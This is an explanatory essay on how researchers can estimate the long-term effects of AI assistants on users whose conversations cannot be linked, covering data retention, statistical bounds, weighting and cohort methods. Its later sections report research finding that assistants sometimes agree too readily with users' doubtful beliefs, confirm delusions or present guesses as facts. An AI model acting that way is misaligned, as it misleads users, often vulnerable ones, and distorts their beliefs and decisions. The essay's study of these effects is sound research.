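# Measuring the long-run effects of AI assistants on users who cannot be followed over time

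## Why some users cannot be followed and what is then missing

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for office work and for decisions about their own lives. Researchers in medicine or education would normally measure the same people several times to find out whether such a habit leaves them better or worse off after months or years. They often cannot do this with users of AI assistants, because nothing links a user's conversations to each other.

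A woman describes the past year with her partner to an AI assistant, asks whether she should leave him, and closes the window after forty minutes. Six months later she may have left, stayed, or left and gone back, and she may or may not be glad of it. The company that runs the assistant has at most a transcript of the conversation. Conversations like hers are fairly common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 6% of these sought personal guidance, and 12% of that group, roughly 4,500 conversations, concerned relationships. The researchers write that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or how people acted afterwards, and they suggest interviewing users later to find out.

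A session is one conversation with an assistant. An identifier is anything that marks two sessions as coming from the same person or device, such as an account, a cookie (a small file that a website stores in the browser) or a scrambled form of a network address. Linkage means joining records of the same person from different times or sources. Unlinked records are session records without a usable identifier.

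### How sessions lose their identifier

Some people never supply an identifier. Visitors can use ChatGPT without signing up, and according to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* their chats remain accessible only for the current session in the same browser. A logged-out visitor can hold only one conversation at a time and loses it when starting another. These limits describe what the visitor can reopen, not what OpenAI's servers log about the browser or connection, so OpenAI might still hold an identifier for a chat that the visitor can no longer find.

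Account holders can also use temporary chats. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, these chats stay out of the user's history and create no memories, which are the notes about a user that ChatGPT carries from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The user can let a temporary chat draw on existing memories, so months of earlier use may shape a session that adds nothing to the user's history or memories.

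Ordinary saved chats can disappear too, but later. When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI also removes deleted chats within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Google deletes activity in its Gemini assistant after 18 months by default, and users can change that to 3 or 36 months or switch automatic deletion off. These periods limit what anyone can reconstruct. If the woman deletes her chat the next morning, the record is gone about five months before there is an outcome to compare it with. If she doesn't delete it and an 18-month rule applies, it will still exist at six months but not at two years. Anthropic keeps chats in de-identified form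 for up to five years where users allow training on them, and it keeps feedback that users submit for five years. The records kept longest therefore either lack the user's identity or come from users who chose to give feedback.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that process requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac and delete the user's data after replying. The device encrypts each request so that only certified servers can read it, and a third-party relay hides the device's network address before the request reaches Apple's system. The request also carries a single-use credential based on a blind signature, a technique in which the issuer signs a token without seeing it and can later confirm that the token is valid without knowing who received it. Apple therefore has nothing it can use to link two requests from the same phone, even if they are sent a minute apart. The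 company has since begun to run the system in Google's data centres as well, and *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the requirement that servers retain no user data.

People also reach models through another company's product. The search company DuckDuckGo runs Duck.ai, a chat service that passes prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. It first removes the network address and other personal metadata, so every request appears to the model companies to come from DuckDuckGo, according to its *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*. Those companies have agreed to delete prompts and replies straight after answering, with listed exceptions. For its own statistics, DuckDuckGo samples single messages at random, sorts each into one of about 40 topics and discards the text. It keeps the topic and a few details such as the hour, the model and the approximate country. Because it draws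 each message independently and stores no identifier, nobody can later work out whether two entries came from the same person. Other businesses build products directly on Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic deletes those inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Even within those 30 days, perhaps only the business that built the product knows who was typing.

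When users run a model on their own computers, no company is involved in the exchange. Ollama distributes software for running models this way, and its *Privacy Policy* states that the company does not collect and cannot access prompts and responses processed locally.

Finally, records can be misleading even when users have identifiers. OpenAI recommends having one account under a private email address for personal use and a separate one under a work address. A person who follows this advice appears in the records as two people, each using the assistant less than that person actually does. OpenAI also warns that someone who loses access to a work email on leaving a job will lose the account and its data. Researchers might want to study job changes as an outcome, but a job change can itself end the user's record.

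### Records that nobody can link and records that nobody may link

A company's analysts cannot link a person's sessions, even with permission, if the sessions ran on Apple's servers or a local model, or if the chats are past their deletion date. In many other cases, the records still carry an identifier, but analysts are not allowed to use it.

Anthropic's *Clio* describes a research tool of the same name that has Claude summarise conversations and group them by topic. Human analysts see only the groups, each of which must contain a minimum number of users or conversations. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company never analyses a specific individual's behaviour when it uses Clio for research. It runs a different version for safety work, and a small number of authorised staff can link those results back to accounts. Anthropic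 reports that this work once exposed a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, and the abuse became visible only in the pattern across accounts. The company can therefore look across sessions when it decides that the purpose justifies it.

One large study was limited by both privacy policy and deletion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. The researchers report that privacy restrictions confined them to single transcripts, and they consider it a serious limitation that they could not see what a user did in other conversations. They also wanted to look back over a year, but Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited period, and a change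 of policy could not have recovered the deleted ones. They instead used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which the company stores for longer.

In the guidance study, some of the missing information was probably available. Anthropic needed some way to tell users apart to reduce 1 million conversations to 639,000 by unique user. The 361,000 conversations it removed were presumably further sessions by people already in the sample, and an analyst could have used them to observe the same person more than once.

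Whom researchers should ask for data depends on whether a user's records can be linked. If only a rule prevents it, the company can change the rule, or the user can agree to let researchers read her own account. Whether companies should relax such rules is disputed, because a record that lets researchers follow someone's life can let others follow it too. If no link exists, the user herself is the only source left. Some services fall between these cases. Duck.ai removes network addresses by technical means, but deletion at most of the model companies behind it depends on agreements, and Apple points out that outsiders generally can't verify a service's promise not to log data.

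### The definition of a long-run effect

Suppose that someone did find the woman after six months, and that she rated her satisfaction with life at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. From that number alone nobody can tell whether the assistant did her good. The long-run effect of assistant use is the difference it makes to a person's outcome weeks, months or years later, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Write Y₁ for her satisfaction at six months in the course of life in which she had the conversation, and Y₀ for her satisfaction at the same date in the course in which she did not. Then

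effect = Y₁ − Y₀

If her satisfaction without the conversation, Y₀, would have been 4, the conversation raised it by 2 points. If Y₀ would have been 7, the conversation lowered it by 1 point. The observed 6 is consistent with both. She can't both have the conversation and not have it, so no record, however complete, can contain her satisfaction in both cases.

Measuring an effect also requires describing what the user would have done without the assistant. She might have asked her sister, a therapist, another assistant or nobody. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned having sought other support, from family and friends to professionals and digital sources. The same conversation could be a loss for someone who would otherwise have seen a good therapist and a gain for someone who would have asked no one. A study must also define "use", because the effects of one evening's advice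 and of a year of nightly conversations are separate things to measure.

A session that cannot be linked to others therefore lacks three kinds of information. The first is past exposure, which includes how much the person had used assistants before and for what. The second is the later outcome, and the third is a comparison, meaning some estimate of Y₀. A company that linked all of a user's sessions perfectly would have most of the first, apart from use of other companies' products. It would learn the second only when users came back and reported what they had done. It would still have no estimate of Y₀, so it would not know how its advice had affected the woman's life.

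### Random assignment, standard deviation and confidence interval

People who asked an assistant about leaving a partner were probably unhappier to begin with than people who did not, so a gap between the two groups six months later might reflect only that. Random assignment removes this problem. Suppose 1,000 people facing such a decision agree to let a coin toss settle whether they get an assistant for six months. The toss does not depend on how unhappy, rich or stubborn they are, so the two groups will be alike on average in all such traits, including those nobody thought to measure. A later difference between the groups then comes from the assistant or from chance. This comparison gives the average effect over the group, but not the effect on any one participant.

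In an invented example, 500 people with the assistant average 6.3 on the satisfaction scale and 500 without it average 6.1. Whether 0.2 points is a lot depends on how much scores vary from person to person, which researchers usually measure with the standard deviation. This is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If it is 2 points and the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within 2 points of the mean. The assistant's effect is then 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 standard deviations. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales.

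A confidence interval shows how far luck could have moved the result. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2, the typical error in the difference is √(2²/500 + 2²/500), or about 0.13 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that error to either side of the estimated difference of 0.2, from about −0.05 to 0.45. If researchers repeated the whole trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true average effect. This interval includes zero, so the trial would be compatible with a modest benefit, no effect, or a very slight harm. With 5,000 people in each group, the interval would shrink to between 0.12 and 0.28.

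Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is very narrow because the sample included 1.5 million conversations, but it accounts only for sampling error. They consider the figure a probable lower bound, since a user who acts on bad advice may never return to mention it, and more transcripts would not correct for that.

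Each family of methods in the following sections supplies some of the three pieces (exposure, later outcome and comparison), and researchers have to assume the rest. Reading single conversations shows the exposure within one session and occasionally some sign of an outcome. Contacting a sample of users again gives the later outcome, and codes used in place of names let researchers link it to what the same person reported earlier. Randomised trials with volunteers add the comparison, for as long as the volunteers keep answering. When the outcome is too far off to wait for, researchers try to predict it from short-term measures. Experiments on a live service create a comparison among users whom the company cannot recognise when they return, for instance by assigning whole districts instead of individuals. Statistics on whole populations, such as divorce or employment figures, cover everyone's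 outcomes, including those of people who run a model on their own laptops, but they seldom show who used an assistant, so researchers have to estimate exposure.

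## What unlinked conversation records can and cannot show

Suppose a company draws a random sample of conversations every month, strips out the identifiers, and uses an automatic classifier to label each one for some trait. In the examples below the trait is dependence, meaning that a user would struggle to make ordinary decisions without the assistant. After a year the company has twelve figures for how common dependence is. It can tell whether the figure rose or fell, but not whether any particular person became dependent or recovered.

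### Shares at two dates

In the simplest case, the same people use the assistant in March and in September, and the analyst knows exactly what share of them is dependent in each month. Call the March share a, the September share b, and the share dependent in both months p. Nobody has measured p, but a and b limit it. Everyone who counts towards p also counts towards a and towards b, so p cannot exceed the smaller of the two. If a and b add up to more than 100%, the two groups must also overlap by at least the excess. Hence

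max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ p ≤ min(a, b)

These limits are the Fréchet bounds. Larger samples do not narrow them, because every value of p between the limits is compatible with the same two shares.

If 10% of users are dependent in March and 10% in September, p, the share who were dependent in both months, could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. If p is 10%, the same people were dependent both times, and the company would have a small group with a lasting problem. If p is 0, everyone who was dependent in March had recovered by September and an equal number of other people had become dependent, so the problem would be temporary but affect at least twice as many people. The company's monthly chart could show the same flat line in both cases.

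The analyst can learn more when the shares are higher, because if they add up to more than 100%, some users must have been dependent on both dates. With 60% dependent in March (a) and 70% in September (b), the shares add up to 130%, so the share dependent on both dates (p) lies between 30% and 60%. The share of all users who became dependent, b − p, is then between 10% and 40%, and the share who recovered, a − p, is between 0 and 30%. The records give only the difference between these two shares exactly, which is 10 points. However, the traits that worry researchers tend to be rare, and for a rare trait the lower limit on p is zero.

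Adding unlinked records from more months does not help show whether the same users stay dependent. If 60% of users are dependent in each of three months, it is possible that no one is dependent in all three, because the shares add up to 180% and would have to exceed 200% to guarantee an overlap. If 10% are dependent in each of ten months, the share who are dependent at some point could be anything from 10%, if they are the same users every month, to 100%, if they are different users every month.

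### Sessions and people

The bounds are calculated from shares of people, which a random sample of sessions does not provide. Someone who opens the assistant every day is about thirty times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who opens it once a month. Suppose a service has 900 light users, who each have 1 session a month, and 100 heavy users, who each have 30. Suppose also that 1% of the light users and 20% of the heavy users are dependent, and that a classifier can tell from any one session whether the user is dependent.

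| | People | Dependent people | Sessions | Sessions by dependent people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 900 | 9 | 900 | 9 |
| Heavy users | 100 | 20 | 3,000 | 600 |
| All | 1,000 | 29 | 3,900 | 609 |

Twenty-nine of the 1,000 people (2.9%) are dependent, and they account for 609 of the 3,900 sessions (15.6%). The 15.6% measures how often a company's assistant is talking to a dependent person, while the 2.9% measures how many people are affected.

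The session-level rate can also change when nobody becomes more or less dependent. If the heavy users double their use to 60 sessions a month and the same 29 people remain dependent, dependent people account for 1,209 of 6,900 sessions, and the rate rises from 15.6% to 17.5%.

An analyst who knows how many sessions each user had can undo the distortion by giving every session a weight of one over that number. Write dᵢ = 1 if session i comes from a dependent user and 0 if it does not, and nᵢ for the number of sessions that user had in the month. Then

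person-level rate = Σ(dᵢ / nᵢ) / Σ(1 / nᵢ)

A light user's only session counts as 1, and each of a heavy user's thirty sessions counts as 1/30, so all thirty together count as one person. The weighted fraction is (9 + 600/30) / (900 + 3,000/30) = 29/1,000, or 2.9% again. No calculation from March's sessions can include people who had none that month, such as someone who gave up the assistant in February, for good or bad reasons.

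Companies that hold identifiers can sample by user instead. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses two samples from the same group of about 130,000 users. In one, users were represented in proportion to how much they wrote, and in the other, no user contributed more than six messages. Such a cap removes only part of the distortion. If the analyst in the example took at most six sessions from each user, 129 of the 1,500 remaining sessions (8.6%) would come from dependent people, and the analyst would still need the weights.

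Without an identifier, researchers can learn nᵢ only by asking users, for instance with a question at the end of the session about how often they used the assistant in the past month. The correction then depends on accurate answers. If every heavy user says 15 instead of 30, each of them counts as two people and the estimate becomes 49/1,100, or 4.5%. Errors that cancel out on average still bias the estimate. If half the heavy users in each group, dependent or not, say 15 and the other half say 45, their average answer is right, but the estimate is about 3.5%, because answering 15 adds 1/30 to a session's weight while answering 45 subtracts only 1/90. The estimate stays correct only if everyone's answer is wrong by the same factor.

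That seems unlikely for a habit that some people are embarrassed about. Chatterji and colleagues expect people's reports of their own use to be biased, and Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, write that survey respondents systematically under-report because they want to make a good impression. If only the 20 dependent heavy users understate their sessions by half, the estimate rises to 4.8%, so their embarrassment would make dependence look more common than it is.

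### Changed users and new users

So far the people using the service have stayed the same. On a growing service they don't, and a group average can shift because different people are in the group, without anyone in it changing. This is called composition change. Suppose that 1,000 users write sentences of 10 words on average in April. By September they write 10.5 words, and 1,000 newcomers have joined who write 14.5. The average over everyone is now 12.5. If nobody has left, the change in the average has two parts:

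change = (change among those who stayed) + (newcomers' share) × (newcomers' average − stayers' average)

Here that is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 words. Unlinked records show the total but not its two parts, and only the first part, 0.5 words, is a change in anyone's behaviour.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) separated the two parts in real data, using conversations from the English-language interface of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. Microsoft recognises Copilot users by a combination of account logins and cookies. The researchers wanted to start from each person's first conversation, but the data did not mark it, so they left out everyone who appeared before April and treated the remaining users as new.

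From what remained, Hicke and Tomlinson drew two samples covering April to September. The population sample contained 175,061 conversations, about 1,000 chosen at random from each day, and is close to what an analyst without identifiers would have. The user sample contained all 812,650 conversations held by 11,905 people. Most people use such a service on only a few days, so a plain random sample of users would have included very few frequent ones. They therefore drew about 250 people who had been active on one day, about 250 active on two days, and so on up to fifty or more.

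In the population sample, messages per conversation and the length of users' sentences both grew to about 1.5 times their starting levels. Simple factual queries fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten. More demanding requests for information rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Conversations in which the user only wanted to reach a website fell from 5.3% to 1.7%.

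In the user sample, Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four equal stretches and compared the last with the first. The complexity of people's messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6 to 10%. The share of conversations in which the assistant completed the user's task rose by 0 to 2%. The kinds of task each person brought barely changed, although people spread their requests over 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject over time. Hicke and Tomlinson estimated that the corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large as these individual changes, and that the differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large.

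To find out where the population trend came from, researchers took people who had been active on only one to four days and grouped them by when they started. Those who started later already wrote and asked in the way the population was moving towards. Most of the trend came from the arrival of people with different habits.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who went on to become frequent users differed from the rest from early on. An analyst with only the 175,061 unlinked conversations would very probably have concluded that people learn, and would have overstated the change in individuals about threefold. Over six months, users seem to write longer sentences and to replace quick look-ups with research and drafting. Frequent users also write more complex messages and finish more of their tasks than occasional users, which would have seemed to confirm that people improve with practice.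 The analyst would also have got the direction of change wrong on one measure, because moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation over time while the population average rose.

The study's quarter-by-quarter comparison requires at least four active days, so it leaves out many of the occasional users who make up much of the population, and nobody knows whether they would have changed had they stayed. An average close to zero can also hide people who changed in opposite directions. The label for completed tasks is poor, since two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a test set, and the researchers treat it mainly as a sign of whether the user had a concrete task at all. Sentence length and task type are only distantly related to anything that matters in a person's life, and the study doesn't compare even the small changes within individuals with what those people would have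 done without Copilot. Still, it is direct evidence that unlinked records can show a clear trend when individual users hardly change.

Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to paid work grew from 53% of ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 73% a year later. The share rose within each sign-up group, and the earliest users followed almost the same curve as users overall, so Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the shift came mainly from changing use among existing users. A trend within a sign-up group may not reflect how individuals changed, because members can leave, and a few who write much more than before can change the group's share of messages. Still, newcomers clearly did not drive this trend as they drove the one at Copilot, so an analyst cannot assume either explanation without some information on when users arrived. Newcomers or changing use among existing users could account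 for the rise over time that Sharma and colleagues saw in conversations with the potential to disempower users.

### Network addresses in place of people

Most researchers outside the companies have no logins or cookies to work with. Many of them use WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering free access to OpenAI's models on the website Hugging Face. Visitors needed no account but had to consent to the release of their chats. The first full release contained about 1 million conversations from 204,736 network addresses. The researchers replaced each address with a hash, a code produced by a one-way calculation that always gives the same code for the same address. They also published the browser details and language settings that arrived with each request. They did not link conversations to users, but they pointed out that others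 could try.

A network address does not reliably identify one person. Zhao and colleagues found that some addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, probably because the user's internet connection had changed, so one person can appear as several. An office or a family can also share one address and appear as a single person with very mixed interests. Before using WildChat-4.8M, the later and larger release, Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. The filter excluded only 3,099 addresses but 677,000 conversations. They warn that their results for individual WildChat users remain imprecise because the filter can miss shared addresses and does not correct for people who appear under several addresses.

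In the same release, Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of about 2.6 million "users" had only one conversation. Many of these may be one-time visitors, and others may be regular users whose address kept changing, but researchers cannot use the hashed codes to distinguish them. Only 837 addresses had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. For their own study, Karnam and colleagues instead asked 300 people to request their complete ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them. These histories covered 714 days on average.

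Records can split one person into several users or merge several people into one, and how much this matters depends on the question. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tests whether someone could recognise who wrote a prompt from its text, and it treats each combination of hashed address, browser and language setting as one user. One person may then appear as several, but the researchers argue that this can only lower their success rate, so the reported rate is conservative. In studies of change over time, such errors do not reliably make the results conservative, because splitting a person shortens the period over which any change could show, and merging several people creates apparent changes that happened to nobody. In an experiment, a person who returns under a new address may receive both versions of the product.

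Split identities also make the weights described earlier inaccurate. If each heavy user in the example spreads 30 sessions over ten addresses, each one appears in the records as ten users with 3 sessions each. Each of those sessions then gets a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/30. The estimated share of dependent people becomes 209/1,900, or 11%, which brings back most of the distortion that the weights had removed.

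Researchers also need identifiers to estimate margins of error accurately. Fifty conversations with one person tell a researcher less about users in general than fifty conversations with fifty people, and treating them as independent gives confidence intervals that are too narrow. *RAW* (2026), a study of how users of deployed models react to refusals, allowed for this by grouping WildChat conversations by user. In the subset with the largest correction, 76% of conversations came from repeat users, and the standard error (the typical error due to chance) became 6.55 times as large. Since that error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 43,000 such conversations gave about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent ones. Nobody can make this correction with fully unlinked records, so very narrow intervals from such data deserve some suspicion.

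Hicke and Tomlinson also warn of problems that better identifiers would not fix. WildChat's visitors are not typical users of AI assistants. Their mix of tasks and subjects is closest to that of the most active Copilot users, perhaps because Hugging Face mainly attracts people with a technical interest. Much of the later data also does not come from ordinary conversation. In the full release, 39% of conversations begin with a long block of text that at least 99 others share, which suggests that programs sent many of them. About 200,000 use a single template that sets up a playful chat character for an online game. For this reason, Hicke and Tomlinson used only the conversations from before September 2024. Apparent changes in the public's habits in WildChat may partly reflect when someone started running a script.

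### Cohort averages and bounds on movement

Economists have had a similar problem for decades, because many countries survey a new random sample of households each year. *Pseudo panels and repeated cross-sections* (Verbeek, 2007) reviews what economists can recover from such data. The main method, which Angus Deaton proposed in 1985, is to follow groups instead of individuals. Surveys in 2024 and 2026 will sample different people, but both will include people born between 1985 and 1994. Researchers can treat the average of such a group, called a cohort, as if it were one person surveyed repeatedly.

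The method is useful because it can remove fixed differences between people. Suppose that a person's life satisfaction at time t is

yᵢₜ = βxᵢₜ + αᵢ + uᵢₜ

where xᵢₜ is the person's use of assistants, β is the effect of one more session a month, αᵢ stands for everything lasting about the person, such as a tendency to loneliness, and uᵢₜ for passing influences. Lonely people may use assistants more and also be less satisfied, which would distort a simple comparison of users with non-users. Averaging over cohort c gives

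ȳ꜀ₜ = βx̄꜀ₜ + ᾱ꜀ₜ + ū꜀ₜ

If the cohort always contains the same people and the samples are large, average loneliness ᾱ꜀ₜ stays nearly constant, so it cancels out when the researcher measures changes from one survey to the next.

In an invented example, average use among people born from 1985 to 1994 rises from 2 to 6 sessions a month, and their average satisfaction falls from 7.0 to 6.8. Among people born from 1955 to 1964, use rises from 1 to 2 sessions and satisfaction rises from 7.2 to 7.3. The younger cohort's use therefore rose by 3 sessions more than the older cohort's, and its change in satisfaction was 0.3 points lower. If everything else affected the two cohorts equally, each additional monthly session lowered satisfaction by 0.1 points.

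Verbeek stresses that the conditions are demanding. Each person must belong to the same cohort at all dates, and the survey must record the characteristic that defines the cohorts for every respondent. Birth year can define a cohort, but earnings and heavy use cannot, because they change. The cohorts must also change their use by different amounts. If every cohort increased its use equally, researchers could not separate the effect of assistants from that of anything else that happened in those years. Finally, nothing else may affect the cohorts in the same uneven way. If rents rose sharply in the same period and mostly hurt the young, researchers using this method would attribute the resulting dissatisfaction to AI.

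The samples must also be large. A cohort's observed average measures its true average with error (Verbeek and Nijman, 1992). If one year's sample happens to include more lonely people, it will show both more assistant use and less satisfaction, which brings back the bias the method was supposed to remove. Published studies have often used a few hundred people per cohort and date, and a well-known study by Browning, Deaton and Irish had 190 on average. Verbeek cites a later argument that the number should be much larger, possibly 2,000 or more. In the example above, with a standard deviation of 2 points and 190 people in each of the four groups, the difference of −0.3 would have a typical error of 0.29, so it could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 people in each group, the error would be 0.09.

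The conditions exclude most conversation records from AI services. DuckDuckGo's topic counts, for instance, include no birth year and no outcome. Users born between 1985 and 1994 are not a fixed group, because people in that age range keep joining and leaving, as they did at Copilot. A country's whole population born in those years is fixed except for deaths and migration, but studying it requires a survey that also reaches people who never use an assistant and asks everyone about both use and satisfaction. Conversation records would at most help to check the answers about use. Verbeek notes that surveys with a new sample each time are much less affected by people dropping out or refusing to answer than a followed sample, a group of users who agree to be measured more than once.

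Cohort averages don't show how individuals change within a cohort. If 10% of a birth cohort is dependent in both years, the Fréchet bounds allow anything from complete persistence to complete turnover. Development economists face the same question about poverty, because a constant poverty rate can mean that the same families are always poor or that many families are poor for a while. *Measuring Poverty Dynamics with Synthetic Panels Based on Repeated Cross-Sections* (Dang and Lanjouw, 2022) develops a procedure for countries where surveys rarely return to the same households. With such methods, researchers predict the missing earlier observation for each person in the later survey, using people in the earlier survey who have the same fixed characteristics, such as birth year and sex.

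The prediction leaves a personal part unexplained, and the result depends on how far that part persists, but researchers can calculate both extremes. If it persists fully, the share dependent at both dates is as large as the two separate shares permit. If it does not persist at all, dependence in March is related to dependence in September only through the fixed characteristics, and without any such characteristics the share dependent at both dates is a × b. Assuming that persistence lies between these extremes narrows the range from 30–60% to 42–60% for shares of 60% and 70%, but only from 0–10% to 1–10% for shares of 10% and 10%.

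Fixed characteristics help if they predict the trait well. Suppose the dependence rate at both dates is 18% in half the population and 2% in the other half. The lower limit then rises from 1% to 1.6%, still far below 10%. The range also assumes that people who were dependent in March are at least as likely as similar people to be dependent in September. This is plausible for poverty, but it could fail for AI assistants if many of the people who relied on one most heavily became alarmed and stopped using it.

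## Signs of harm and benefit within a single conversation

An analyst who cannot link sessions can still read each one closely. The transcript of the woman's forty-minute chat might show how distressed she was, whether the assistant called her partner abusive based only on her account, and whether she asked it to write the message that would end the relationship. If she reopened the same chat the next day, it might also show that she had sent the message. People cannot read millions of such chats, and most users would not want strangers reading theirs, so Anthropic uses language models to read them.

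### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic's tool Clio first extracts features from each conversation. A simple program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, Claude reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user wanted, in at most two sentences and without names. A second model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts similar lists together, often into thousands of groups.

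Claude labels each group by comparing 50 answers from inside it with 50 from just outside, then writing a short name and description that distinguish the group. It then arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and narrow down to requests for help with a dark comedy. Anthropic estimates that a run over 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Claude also removes group descriptions that contain private information, including anything that points to a small business or a village as well as to a person. Anthropic tested Clio's safeguards on 5,000 conversations, using a model as the auditor. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions.

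In research runs, Clio uses account information to enforce a minimum number of accounts and conversations per group. It does not put one person's conversations in order, so nobody can tell from its output whether people in a group about breakups came back calmer a month later. The version for safety work drops these minimums and the final privacy check.

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful or unethical subjects. Human reviewers read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary tended to include the most harmful request and omit others.

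These tests show that Clio can usually identify what a conversation is about. Judging whether a conversation harmed someone is harder, and a high score on topics does not prove that a model can do it. Clio is also unsuited to rare events, because it keeps a group of conversations only if the pattern recurs across many accounts.

### Potential and actual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues used Clio with added classifiers to look for what they call situational disempowerment. They define people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone deeply values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands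 about the illness. That control creates a potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses it.

A single conversation can have reality, value judgement and action distortion potential at once. Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant confirms doubtful beliefs or presents guesses as facts, for instance by telling a woman what her partner secretly thinks. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether her partner's behaviour is forgivable. Action distortion potential arises when users hand the assistant a decision or an act that depends on their values, such as writing the message that ends the relationship.

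The researchers rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild reality distortion potential, and confirming a delusion counts as severe. They used the same scale for four amplifying factors, which might make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves. The factors are that the user treats the assistant as an authority, becomes emotionally attached to it, cannot function without it, or is vulnerable, for instance because of a crisis or isolation.

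A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 of 1,499,397. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations for their potential to disempower the user. Where it rated this potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the user had actually been disempowered, such as regret or acting on a false belief.

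Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

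The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. For software development, which made up roughly 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. A service used less for programming would therefore have a higher overall rate even if its assistant behaved the same way.

In the conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the assistant most often agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and it rarely invented things. The user then built on the agreement and asked for more, and in most groups of such conversations the distortion grew as the conversation went on. An analyst can observe this change in a person without linking separate conversations, but only over the length of one conversation.

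### What a rate counts

All these rates are shares of conversations, so they give heavy users more weight than light ones. They may not be comparable with another company's figures, which may be shares of messages or users instead. Suppose 400 users have a total of 1,000 conversations, each 20 messages long. One user has two conversations that each contain five messages about suicide, and nobody else mentions it. The rate is 0.05% of messages, 0.2% of conversations and 0.25% of users.

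Anthropic's guidance study counts each user once, so its 6% is closer to a share of people, but it still depends on which of a person's conversations were sampled. Someone who asks for guidance in one conversation out of twenty will usually be counted as not asking for any. The share of users who ever seek guidance must therefore be higher than 6%, but the study can't show by how much.

Definitions matter as much as units. Two companies may both report "emotional dependence" when one means a daily habit and the other means an inability to function without the assistant. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales so that others could apply the same definitions to different assistants.

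### How well the classifiers work

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure counts a "severe" from the model and a "moderate" from the person as agreement, even though the published rates of severe cases depend on that boundary. Because there was only one labeller, the test cannot show how often two careful people would disagree.

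False alarms are a serious problem when the thing being counted is rare. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated just 0.5% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 550 of the 1,140, or nearly half. A test of 50 conversations would probably not reveal any such errors. The researchers had also deliberately filled the test set with severe cases, so it is weak evidence of how the model rates ordinary ones.

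There are also errors in the other direction. When the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the small model discarded about 12% of those in which the large one found moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues present their results as a broad picture, not precise estimates, which seems right because the order of magnitude is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

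They also found that disempowerment potential generally became more common as each amplifying factor became more severe. This is plausible, but the same model rated both from the same text, so part of the correlation could come from the rating method. For example, a user who writes that the assistant knows best may raise the scores for both authority and delegated judgement with one sentence.

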